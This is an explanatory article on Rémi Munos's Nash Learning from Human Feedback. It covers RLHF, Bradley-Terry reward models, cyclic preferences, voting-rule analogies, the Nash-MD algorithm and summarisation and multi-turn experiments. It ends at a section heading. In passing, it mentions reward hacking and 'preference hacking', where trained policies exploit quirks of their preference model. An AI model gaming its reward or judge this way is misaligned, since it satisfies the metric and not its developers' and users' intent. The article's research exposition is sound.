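# Rémi Munos on Nash Learning from Human Feedback and preference-based alignment

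## Rémi Munos and the standard way to train on human preferences

Rémi Munos, a French researcher in reinforcement learning, and his coauthors propose training language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, without first reducing those comparisons to a score for each answer. They aim for a model whose answers people prefer at least half the time when compared with any other model's.

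Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Developers use it late in training to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Their standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on a score, and Munos and his coauthors depart from it on that point. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) is the main statement of their alternative. The paper has eighteen authors, nine of whom claim an equal share in it, so the position is not Munos's alone.

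### Career and earlier research

Munos studied cognitive science at the EHESS in Paris and then defended a doctorate on reinforcement learning in 1997, according to *Rémi Munos*, a profile on the French AI trade site ActuIA. He was an associate professor at the École Polytechnique from 2000 to 2006 and then worked in Lille for Inria, the French national institute for computer science research, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Rémi Munos*. He became a research director at Inria and later ran the Paris laboratory of Google DeepMind, his affiliation on the Nash learning paper.

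His current employer is less clear. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, December 2025), which was included in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, lists him at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) lists him at Inria. He may have returned to Inria, or he may hold both posts. The date he left DeepMind is also unclear.

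ML Anthology's author page *Munos, Remi* has 173 entries. They include work on bandit problems (choosing among options with unknown payoffs), tree search, distributional reinforcement learning (predicting the whole spread of future rewards instead of their average) and BYOL (a way to learn useful descriptions of images without using labels).

Much of the technique in the preference papers predates them. In 2020 Munos and several coauthors analysed updates that penalise a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, for moving far from an earlier version of itself. RLHF uses the same kind of penalty to keep a language model near its starting point. He had also worked for years on off-policy learning, which means learning from behaviour that some other policy produced. Training today's model on comparisons between an older model's answers is an example. The closest link is to his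 work on games. In 2020 Munos and colleagues published a method for finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone, in games with hidden information. Each player takes its step against an improved version of the opponent, and they proved that the players' current strategies, not only their averages over time, converge to the equilibrium exponentially fast. A 2021 paper with Julien Perolat reached equilibrium by adding a regularising penalty to the game. dblp's bibliography *Rémi Munos* lists both men on the 2022 preprint about Stratego, a board game in which players conceal the identity of their pieces. Nash-MD, the algorithm in the Nash learning paper, is related to these methods in that the policy trains against a modified version of itself.

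Munos does not seem to have given an interview or talk about alignment or AI risk, so his views have to be inferred from his technical papers, which say little about either subject. The impact statement of *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* says that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The conference offered that sentence as a template, so it is weak evidence of what Munos or his co-authors think. The closest the paper comes to a safety argument is a remark that optimising for preferences directly might avoid reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to collect reward without doing what its designers intended.

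### How standard RLHF works

The standard form of RLHF dates from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, and OpenAI popularised it with ChatGPT in 2022. Developers begin with a model that has been trained to predict text and then to imitate example answers. This model is called the reference policy, μ, and the model in training is called the policy, π. For a given prompt, π(y) is the probability that the policy produces the answer y.

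Next, developers collect human comparisons of answers. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. Another tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. A labeller picks the first, and the developers record the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

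From many such records the developers fit a reward model, which takes one answer to a prompt and gives it one number, r(y). Getting from wins and losses to numbers requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a person prefers y to y'. On the right, the function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings.

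Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each answer's true score plus some random error, and picks whichever answer seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a roughly bell-shaped curve, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact chance of picking y. Score gaps therefore add up. If A beats B with a gap of 1 and B beats C with a gap of 1, then A must beat C with a gap of 2, or 88% of the time, whether or not anyone has compared A with C.

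The developers then fit the reward model by maximum likelihood. They adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). This expression depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every answer's score for a prompt does not change it, and the scores have no natural zero.

The last step is the reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate, because the labellers never saw anything like them. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

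maximise (average of r(y) under π) − τ KL(π, μ), where KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y))

The penalty is zero when the policy matches the reference policy and grows as the two move apart. The weight τ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Munos and colleagues keep the penalty in their own method and give two reasons for it. A model fitted to human choices is more accurate on answers like those it was fitted to, and developers sometimes need to stay near a policy they already know to be safe.

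This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If π* is this policy and Z is the rescaling constant, then r(y) = τ log(π*(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives τ log Z − τ KL(π, π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

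A larger τ keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, and their scores are 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time with τ = 1, 52.5% with τ = 10, and more than 99.99% with τ = 0.1. If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, so does the optimal policy, however high the answer's score. For real language models, the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer. Nobody can compute that directly, so training uses sampling and gradual adjustment.

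Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges the solution to express an answer's score in terms of the optimal policy. The score equals τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) plus a constant, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Developers can then substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the recorded comparisons. In principle, this gives the same optimum without a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

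### Why developers like a single score

Reward models appeal to developers mostly for practical reasons. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the model, so ranking 64 candidate answers to a prompt takes 64 passes and a sort, whereas comparing every pair would take 2,016 passes. The difference matters to anyone who generates many answers and keeps the best, or who filters a large dataset for quality.

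A score also fits the existing tools. Reinforcement learning algorithms expect a number as their reward. GRPO, which Song and colleagues use as a baseline, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and judges each one by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. And once the developers have a reward model they can use it again, on new answers, in another training run or to compare two finished models, without paying labellers each time. (Munos and colleagues doubt that it stays reliable once the policy producing the answers has changed.)

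There is also a statistical argument for the Bradley-Terry model. Human comparisons are expensive, and any dataset will cover a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. The model's additivity assumption is restrictive, but it lets each comparison inform predictions about pairs that no labeller has seen. If the assumption is roughly right, that benefit outweighs the restriction.

Zeng and colleagues trace the idea to models of discrete choice, which researchers first used to describe how people tell sensations apart and how they choose between ways of travelling through a city. The theory assumes a person's preferences are complete, meaning they can rank any two options, and transitive, meaning that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. A score can represent such preferences, so it makes sense to call one answer the best. The case for reward models is therefore strongest where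 people broadly agree about what makes an answer better.

### Comparing answers without scoring them

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers to a prompt and gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, P(y ≻ y'). The only built-in constraint is that the probabilities for the two orderings sum to 1, so if y beats y' 70% of the time, y' beats y 30% of the time. The probabilities don't have to come from differences between scores. They suggest building the preference model from a language model by prompting it to pick the better of two answers, then training it on human choices with ordinary supervised learning.

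Without a score, however, it is no longer obvious what the policy should maximise. An answer can do well against one rival and badly against another. Munos and colleagues extend the preference model from answers to whole policies: P(π ≻ π') is the average probability that an answer from π beats an answer from π', over all the prompts and all the answers the two might give. Then they look for the policy with the best worst case:

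max over π, min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

For each candidate policy π, find the opponent π' that does most damage to it. Then choose the candidate that suffers least.

In a simple example based on rock-paper-scissors, a prompt has three possible answers, and everyone prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors. A tie counts as half a win. A policy that always answers "rock" beats scissors but loses every time to an opponent that always answers "paper", so its worst-case win rate is 0%. Mixing rock and paper equally raises the worst case to 25%, because against constant paper the rock half loses and the paper half ties. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time has a 50% win rate against any opponent. No policy can guarantee more than that, because the opponent can copy it, and a policy wins against its own copy half the time.

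This even mixture is the Nash equilibrium of the game. In the setting of Munos and colleagues, a Nash equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that a game of this kind has one. If a majority prefers one answer to each of its rivals, the equilibrium policy gives that answer every time instead of mixing. No set of scores can represent the circular case, because rock would need a higher score than scissors, scissors a higher score than paper, and paper a higher score than rock.

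## Whether one score per answer can represent human preferences

A group's preferences among chatbot answers can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, even if no individual's preferences do. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three answers. The first person ranks the answers y3, y1, y2 from best to worst, the second ranks them y2, y3, y1, and the third ranks them y1, y2, y3. Two of the three people therefore prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1.

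The usual justification for the Bradley-Terry model, which Zeng and colleagues set out, assumes a decision-maker with consistent tastes who makes some random errors. But developers fit reward models to the pooled choices of many people, which can be inconsistent even when each person's tastes are consistent. Most of the Nash learning paper's objections to reward models stem from this problem.

### Pooling people who disagree

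The paper's main example has three types of people. The first type always prefers y2 to y1, the second always prefers y1 to y3, and the third always prefers y3 to y2. On the other pairs each type is indifferent and picks at random. Suppose the three types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. When people compare y2 with y1, the first type chooses y2 and so does half of everyone else, so P(y2 ≻ y1) = 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. The same calculation gives P(y1 ≻ y3) = P(y3 ≻ y2) = 0.675.

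Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to a large number of these comparisons, with the answers drawn with equal probability, ranks the answers by their average win rates: 50.8% for y1, 50% for y3 and 49.2% for y2 (counting an answer against itself as half a win). An RLHF policy trained without a KL penalty would therefore always give y1, although people choose y1 over y2 only 35% of the time, not the roughly 52% that the fitted scores imply.

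The Nash equilibrium assigns y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. In a three-answer cycle like this one, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Every answer wins half the time against this mixture, so no other policy can beat it more than half the time.

Munos and colleagues think the mixture fits a divided population better than a single answer does, and add that it is more stable. If the first type became slightly more common than the other two, the RLHF policy would switch from always giving y1 to always giving y2, while the mixture would barely change.

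The comparison is a little unfair to RLHF because it omits the KL penalty that developers use in practice. If the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability and τ = 0.1, the RLHF policy gives y1 about 45% of the time, y3 32% and y2 23%. y1 reaches 96% only with a much weaker penalty, around τ = 0.01. The penalty can therefore keep RLHF from collapsing onto one answer, but it doesn't correct the order of the scores, so y2 still comes last even though it beats y1.

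The equilibrium also does not weight the answers by group size. The first type is the smallest, at 30% of people, but the answer it favours, y2, gets 35%. The third type makes up 35% of people, and its answer gets 30%.

### The answers people happened to compare

The ranking in that example also depends on which answers the developers showed to people. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the preferences exactly, the gaps between the fitted scores depend on the mix of answers in the training data, though the ranking may stay the same.

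The proof relies on the fact that the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the training data. If an answer won more often than its score implied, raising the score would improve the fit. But the scores can match every average and still be wrong about particular pairs, as with the 52% and 35% above. Suppose the developers show y2 more often. The true average win rate of y1 falls further than the old scores predict, because those scores overestimate its chances against y2. The old scores no longer match the averages, so the best-fitting scores must change.

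If the training data contain y1 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, the ranking changes completely:

| Answer | Average win rate, equal sampling | Average win rate, 60/20/20 sampling |
|---|---|---|
| y1 | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| y2 | 49.2% | 55.5% |
| y3 | 50.0% | 43.0% |

y2 goes from last to first without anyone changing their mind. It mostly faces y1 now, and it beats y1.

Training changes the answers a policy produces, so developers who alternate between collecting comparisons and training will fit each new reward model to a different mix of answers. A preference model's correct output for a given pair doesn't depend on how often that pair appears in the data. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that developers could keep a preference model between rounds and update it with new data, whereas they would have to relearn a reward model.

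Munos and his coauthors concede that the contrast fully holds only for a perfect preference model with unlimited data. A real preference model is more accurate where it has seen more examples, so it also depends on the sample. It also has more to learn, since there are far more pairs of answers than answers. Whether it is less sensitive to the sample than a reward model in practice is an empirical question, and the paper states an expectation but doesn't test it directly.

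### Maximising the score and maximising the win rate

The paper's appendix has a stranger case, in which the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right but maximising the score still produces a policy that loses to another policy. The scores of y1, y2 and y3 are 0, log 9 and log 2, so y2 beats y1 with probability 9/10, y3 beats y1 with probability 2/3, and y2 beats y3 with probability 9/11. If the policy can be chosen freely, always giving y2 is best by both score and preference.

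Suppose, however, that the policy must give y1 exactly twice as often as y2. The highest average score then comes from giving y1 two-thirds of the time and y2 one-third, for an average of log(9)/3, or about 0.73. Always giving y3 also satisfies the constraint, and its average is only log 2, or about 0.69. Yet y3 beats the higher-scoring mixture with probability

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 2/11) = 50/99.

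The two standards diverge because they treat large margins differently. Scores have no upper limit, so an occasional excellent answer can raise the average a lot, whereas a win counts the same whatever its margin. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, note that the two methods belong to one family. If the Nash game uses the logarithm of the odds of winning instead of the probability of winning, and Bradley-Terry holds, the game reduces to standard RLHF.

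The example seems a weak objection to reward models, because the margin is half a percentage point and the constraint is artificial. Munos and colleagues anticipate the complaint about the constraint, arguing that a heavy KL penalty can act much like one. But the example shows only that the two objectives differ. If the scores measure how much people value the answers, the policy with the higher average score is arguably better, even though it loses slightly more often than it wins.

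### How much a score loses in practice

These examples are all constructed. To get evidence from real people, Munos and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model of the same size on 92,820 human comparisons of text summaries. On a test set of comparisons with high-confidence labels, the preference model's accuracy peaked at about 0.78 and the reward model's at about 0.76.

A two-point gap in accuracy is weak evidence against scores. The preference model reads both summaries together, which may help it for reasons unrelated to circular preferences. Accuracy measures only whether a model picked the right winner, so it can't show whether the underlying probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry formula. On the other hand, a high-confidence test set probably leaves out many close calls, where a score might do worst.

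The paper also reports pairwise comparisons of fourteen trained policies, with Google's PaLM 2 language model as the judge. The model's verdicts fit a single ranking almost perfectly. The only circular preferences are among four nearly tied policies, where no win rate exceeds 51.2% and the margin of error is about 2.3 points. This is some evidence that a single ranking can be good enough, at least for whole policies on one task. However, averaging over many prompts could hide circular preferences on individual prompts, and the judge was not human.

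One theoretical argument that the Bradley-Terry model should almost never hold assumes that people rank answers at random. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, under this assumption, the chance that the pooled preferences fit the model becomes vanishingly small. But people's rankings aren't random, since most people will prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one and a polite email to a rude one.

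A defender of reward models can also argue that the probabilities needn't be exact. A developer who wants the best of 64 answers only needs that answer to score highest, and if the preferences contain no cycles or ties, some set of scores will rank the answers correctly. But the standard fitting method may not find those scores, because it ranks answers by their average win rates.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, split preferences into a part that scores can express and a remainder that they can't. They prove that when the remainder is small, the Nash equilibrium stays close to an RLHF solution. In the procedure they study, the first round of Nash training is approximately RLHF, using each answer's average preference over the reference policy's answers as its reward. The remainder affects training from the second round onward. So NLHF adds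 little where people mostly agree, and the case for it depends on how large the remainder is in real data.

### NLHF as a voting rule

Training on pooled comparisons can be seen as an election in which answers are the candidates and labellers are the voters. Standard RLHF resembles the Borda count, which ranks candidates by how many pairwise comparisons they win in total. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that NLHF without a KL penalty corresponds to a different rule, the maximal lottery. This rule picks a winner at random, using the probabilities of the Nash equilibrium, so a candidate that beats every other head to head (a Condorcet winner) is certain to win.

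In their example, five people rank three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery picks blue. The Borda count picks red, which wins seven individual comparisons to blue's six. Without green, Borda would also pick blue, so adding a colour that nobody ranks first changes the Borda winner.

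They tested this by training Gemma 2, a small Google language model, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons. The RLHF policy almost always answered "red", while the policy trained with a self-play method related to NLHF almost always answered "blue". When the preferences were circular, the self-play policy gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one colour arbitrarily. The experiment confirms the theory in a very simple setting with only three possible answers, and it didn't use Nash-MD.

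It isn't obvious that blue is the right answer. Two of the five people rank blue last, while nobody ranks red last. If each person's first choice is worth two points to them, their second one point and their last nothing, red is worth seven points to the group and blue six. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat majority rule as a requirement for alignment, but someone who prefers compromise could reasonably disagree.

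The same feature limits the claim that NLHF respects diversity. Suppose there are two answers, and 51% of people prefer A to B. A is the Condorcet winner, so the unpenalised equilibrium gives A every time and the other 49% never get their preferred answer. The policy in the three-group example mixes answers because the preferences form a cycle, but a population can be deeply divided without such a cycle. The stability that Munos and colleagues point to also disappears here, since the equilibrium switches entirely to B if support for A drops from 51% to 49%.

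A KL penalty softens this in both NLHF and RLHF. With equal reference probabilities, NLHF gives A about 73% of the time at τ = 0.01, and RLHF does the same at τ = 0.04. With only two answers, switching methods does little more than change the penalty weight.

Shi and colleagues find that when there is no Condorcet winner and no pair of answers is exactly tied, NLHF always mixes several answers, all from the smallest group whose members beat every answer outside it. These properties are fairly robust, since they depend mostly on correctly identifying which answer the majority prefers in each pair. But they also find that no smooth transformation of the preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target distribution, even if Bradley-Terry holds, so a developer can't count on this kind of game to make a policy's answers mirror the spread of opinion.

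### Average benefit and the people left out

Another way to judge the methods is by how much people value the answers they get. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person privately values every answer between 0 and 1, and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A parameter β sets how reliably those choices track the values. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

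If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Comparisons give little information about how strongly people feel. Suppose a small minority strongly prefers one answer, and a large majority slightly prefers the alternatives. With the right group sizes, every pair of answers can split 50–50. The minority's answer then has the highest average value, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the rest.

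NLHF achieves this bound exactly, with or without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy. Its equilibrium policy must win at least half of comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as large as NLHF's when there is no limit and β is high, and it can grow exponentially in β when there is a limit.

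This is probably the strongest theoretical result in NLHF's favour, though at β = 5 it guarantees only that people get at least 39% of the best possible average value. RLHF's exponential failure also requires the answers in the comparisons to differ greatly from those the reference policy tends to give. The scores are then most accurate for comparisons with an answer that the trained policy can rarely give, and they can badly misrank the other answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself.

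A policy with a good average win rate can also serve some people badly. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that NLHF considers only average win rates. An answer that half the population strongly prefers and the other half strongly rejects can have the same win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. They propose giving extra weight to bad outcomes, and report that this improved safety in their tests without a statistically significant fall in the overall win rate. Koriyama and Liang have the opposite concern. They consider NLHF more pessimistic than reward-based training because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent, and they doubt that this always suits a generative model. These criticisms can both be true because NLHF is pessimistic about rival policies but averages over people.

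Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that NLHF's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not groups within it. Their method extends the guarantee to every group specified in advance by learning one policy that can answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under their method. If half of users want one answer and half want another, a policy that can distinguish the two groups can satisfy everyone, while any policy that treats all users alike will disappoint half of them on average, whether it learns from scores or from comparisons.

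## How Nash learning works and what its experiment found

### Adding a penalty to the game

Munos and colleagues don't train towards the equilibrium of the plain preference game. They first add a KL penalty for each player, so one player chooses π to maximise, and the other chooses π' to minimise,

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ)

Each player loses points for straying from the reference policy and gains points when the opponent strays. The game is still symmetric, so a policy playing against a copy of itself scores 1/2.

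The plain game can have many equilibria. If people split evenly between two answers, for example, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. The penalised game has only one, which Munos and colleagues prove with a general theorem about concave games. A shorter argument also works. Suppose two different policies, π₁ and π₂, were both equilibria. No policy scores above 1/2 against an equilibrium, and their scores against each other sum to 1, so each scores 1/2 against the other. Against π₂, a policy halfway between them has a win rate equal to the average of theirs, but its KL penalty is smaller than the average of theirs because the KL divergence is strictly convex. It therefore scores above 1/2 against π₂, which contradicts the assumption that π₂ is an equilibrium.

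This single equilibrium satisfies

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

where P(y ≻ π*) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from π*. It is the RLHF solution with a win rate in place of the score. The catch is that π* appears on both sides. A reward model's scores stay fixed during training, but an answer's win rate changes whenever the policy does. Zeng and colleagues describe this harder optimisation problem as the cost of dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption.

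### One step of Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues solve the game with Nash-MD. The "MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that, in this setting, update probabilities by multiplying them. Each round has a step size η and three operations:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ). This is a geometric mixture, meaning a weighted average of the log-probabilities.
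2. Find each answer's win rate against the mixture, P(y ≻ π_mix).
3. Reweight the mixture: π_new(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)).

In the earlier example with three groups of people, y2 beats y1 65% of the time, y1 beats y3 67.5% of the time, and y3 beats y2 67.5% of the time. This illustration uses a reference policy that gives the three answers equal probability, a starting policy that strongly favours y1, τ = 0.1 and η = 1.

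| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Mixture with the reference policy | 0.573 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Win rate against the mixture | 50.5% | 54.9% | 43.7% |
| New policy | 0.576 | 0.224 | 0.200 |

y2 has the best win rate because it beats y1, which the mixture gives most often. y3 loses to y1, so the reweighting takes back what the mixing gave it. The penalised equilibrium here is about (0.356, 0.327, 0.317), and this one step cuts the policy's KL distance from it from 0.121 to 0.098.

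The paper's main theorem covers many such steps. If the step size shrinks as 2/(τ(t+2)), where t counts the rounds, then after T rounds

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

The proof shows that each round multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ητ and adds an error of at most 2η². Smaller steps make less progress but add much less error, so the distance goes to zero if the steps shrink at the right rate.

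The theorem's guarantee is weak when the penalty weight τ is small. The bound takes about 8,000 rounds to fall to 0.1 when τ = 0.1, but it is still 12.5 after 10,000 rounds when τ = 0.008, the value used in the paper's experiment. Actual progress can be much faster than the bound, as the worked example shows.

The theorem is useful mainly because it applies to the last policy. Many older methods for solving games, such as fictitious play (where each player responds to the average of the opponent's past behaviour), guarantee only that the average of all policies converges. To use that average, a developer would have to store every past version of the model and pick one at random for each answer. Nash-MD needs only the current model and the reference model.

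### Does the mixture matter?

Ordinary self-play by online mirror descent starts its update from the mixture, as Nash-MD does. The only difference is that it measures win rates against the current policy instead of the mixture. In the worked example, this gives (0.576, 0.225, 0.199), almost the same result as Nash-MD.

Over many rounds, a policy that always adapts to its current self can circle the equilibrium without reaching it, moving from rock to paper to scissors and back. *COMAL* (2024), which proposes another algorithm for preference games, notes that the basic multiplicative update diverges in games like this when there is no penalty. Munos and colleagues did not expect the last policy of self-play to converge.

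Later proofs weaken that contrast. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, showed that the last policy of penalised self-play converges, with the bound 32C²/(τ²(T+1)). C is at least 1 and depends on how far the policy's probabilities can move from the reference policy's. They assume this distance has a limit. The published version of the Nash paper also mentions a proof that self-play converges in conversations, at a speed that depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives any answer. Nash-MD's bound does not depend on this probability, which is an advantage for language models because they give most possible answers a tiny probability. The advantage is smaller than it would be if self-play did not converge.

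### The version for language models

Munos and colleagues trained language models with an approximation of Nash-MD called Nash-MD-PG, for "policy gradient". The current policy writes one answer, y, and a mixture of the current and reference policies writes another, y'. The preference model compares them, and the algorithm changes the probability of y in proportion to

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)).

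If y has a 70% chance of winning, the preference contributes +0.2. If the policy gives y much more probability than the reference policy does, the penalty reduces that contribution. A person's judgment, recorded as 1 or 0, could replace the preference model's output, but the experiment used the model.

The approximation, Nash-MD-PG, departs from the theorem in several ways. It takes a single gradient step before the opponent changes, whereas Nash-MD finds the best new policy in each round. It also fixes the reference policy's share of the mixture at β, which developers choose separately from τ. In the theorem, that share shrinks as 2/(t+2), so it falls below 0.001 within 2,000 rounds. Munos and colleagues suggest a shrinking β as future work.

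Nash-MD also mixes the probabilities of whole answers, while Nash-MD-PG mixes the probabilities of each next token (a word or piece of a word), since language models write one token at a time. Suppose both policies begin an answer with A or B equally often. After B they agree completely. After A, the current policy continues with c 90% of the time and d 10%, while the reference policy does the reverse. An equally weighted geometric mixture of whole answers begins with A only 37.5% of the time, because it gives less weight to openings after which the policies disagree. A token-by-token mixture begins with A half the time. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference for future work, so their convergence theorem doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

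### The 2023 summarisation experiment

The experiment used a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. Munos and colleagues trained T5X-L, a fairly small Google language model, to imitate example summaries, and used the result as the reference policy. They then trained copies of it for 10,000 steps with different methods. The RLHF baseline learned from the reward model described earlier, while the Nash policies learned from the preference model. The reward and preference models each had 3 billion parameters.

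PaLM 2 Large judged the summaries, with 2,000 samples per pair. The table shows how the policies did against the RLHF baseline. Its last column gives the result under the much smaller preference model used in training, with the KL penalties included and 1,000 comparisons per pair.

| Reference policy's share of the opponent (β) | Win rate over RLHF, PaLM 2 as judge | Score against RLHF under the training objective |
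|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 74.1% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 75.2% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 74.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 66.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.0% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| 1 (fixed starting model) | 14.8% | 16.7% |

The clearest result is that training against a fixed opponent works badly. The policy with β = 1 trained specifically to beat the starting model, yet it did so less often than any other trained policy, 94.3% of the time compared with 99.0% for RLHF. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which the policy exploits quirks of the preference model that show up against one opponent.

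The evidence that a small mixture beats pure self-play is weaker. The policy with β = 0.125 beat the self-play policy 59.2% of the time, but the one with β = 0.25 beat it only 50.4% of the time, well within the margin of error of an even split. Results against RLHF also fall by eight points between β = 0.125 and β = 0.25 and then rise by four, for no obvious reason. Sampling error in the judging is too small to explain the dip easily, so it may be due to chance differences between training runs.

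Self-play scored 74.1% against RLHF under the preference model it was trained to optimize, but roughly tied with it when PaLM 2 was the judge. Part of this gap could come from the KL penalties, if the RLHF policy moved further from the starting model. But the Nash policies may also have learned to produce responses that their preference model favored but a different judge did not.

There are several other reasons why the 59.8% doesn't show that Nash learning is better than RLHF. It is the best result from several settings, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the advantage. The penalty weights also differed, at 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the Nash methods, though they are on different scales. When two responses are nearly equal, the difference in win probability is about a quarter of the difference in score, so 0.008 is equivalent to an RLHF weight of about 0.032.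 In those cases, the Nash policies had somewhat more freedom to move away from the starting model. The preference model was also slightly more accurate than the reward model, so any advantage might come from the better model and not from the equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues say much of this in the paper. Their goal was "not to show the superiority of a method over another one", which would need a larger study, and they did not tune each method heavily. The experiment shows that Nash learning can train a language model about as good as a strong RLHF baseline on one task.

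They also tested Nash-EMA, which avoids storing old policies by using a running average of the model's past weights as the opponent. Its policies won between 32.0% and 51.0% of comparisons with RLHF. Nash-EMA did worse than the best mixtures, possibly because averaging a neural network's weights isn't the same as averaging its behaviour.

### Comparing whole conversations

Nash-MD compares answers one turn at a time, but in a conversation, an answer's value can depend on what comes later. A person judging one turn might prefer a direct reply over a clarifying question, even if the question would have led to a better conversation.

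Munos, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues extended Nash learning to multi-turn conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024). Their algorithm, MTPO, compares two complete conversations and estimates how each turn affects the chance that the whole conversation is preferred. They proved that its last policy converges to the penalised equilibrium.

They tested MTPO on simulated lessons in which one language model taught a topic to another, and Google's Gemini Ultra judged which lesson was better. The variant of MTPO with a Nash-MD-style mixture beat a multi-turn version of RLHF 71.2% of the time with a 770-million-parameter model and 86.1% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The margins were much larger than in the summarisation experiment. However, Gemini Ultra also supplied the training preferences, so the test measures how well each method learned to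 match them.

In the same paper, however, Nash-MD lost to RLHF when the methods learned from judgements of single turns. RLHF won 62.8% of comparisons in one set-up and 56.8% in another, which used a smaller model as judge. Shani and colleagues think the single-turn preference model was inaccurate, and that Nash-MD optimised further for its errors while RLHF stayed closer to the reference policy. If so, a better solution concept can produce worse results when the preference model is poor.

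In another test, a model played a car dealer trying to get a high price. MTPO averaged 58.6 on the benchmark's price measure and RLHF averaged 53.2, with both learning from models fitted to preference data. The preferences came from a Bradley-Terry formula applied to the sale prices, so they contained no cycles that could explain MTPO's advantage. One possible explanation is that MTPO compares answers with those of the current policy, while the reward model reflects the older policy that produced its data.

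### Simpler forms of self-play

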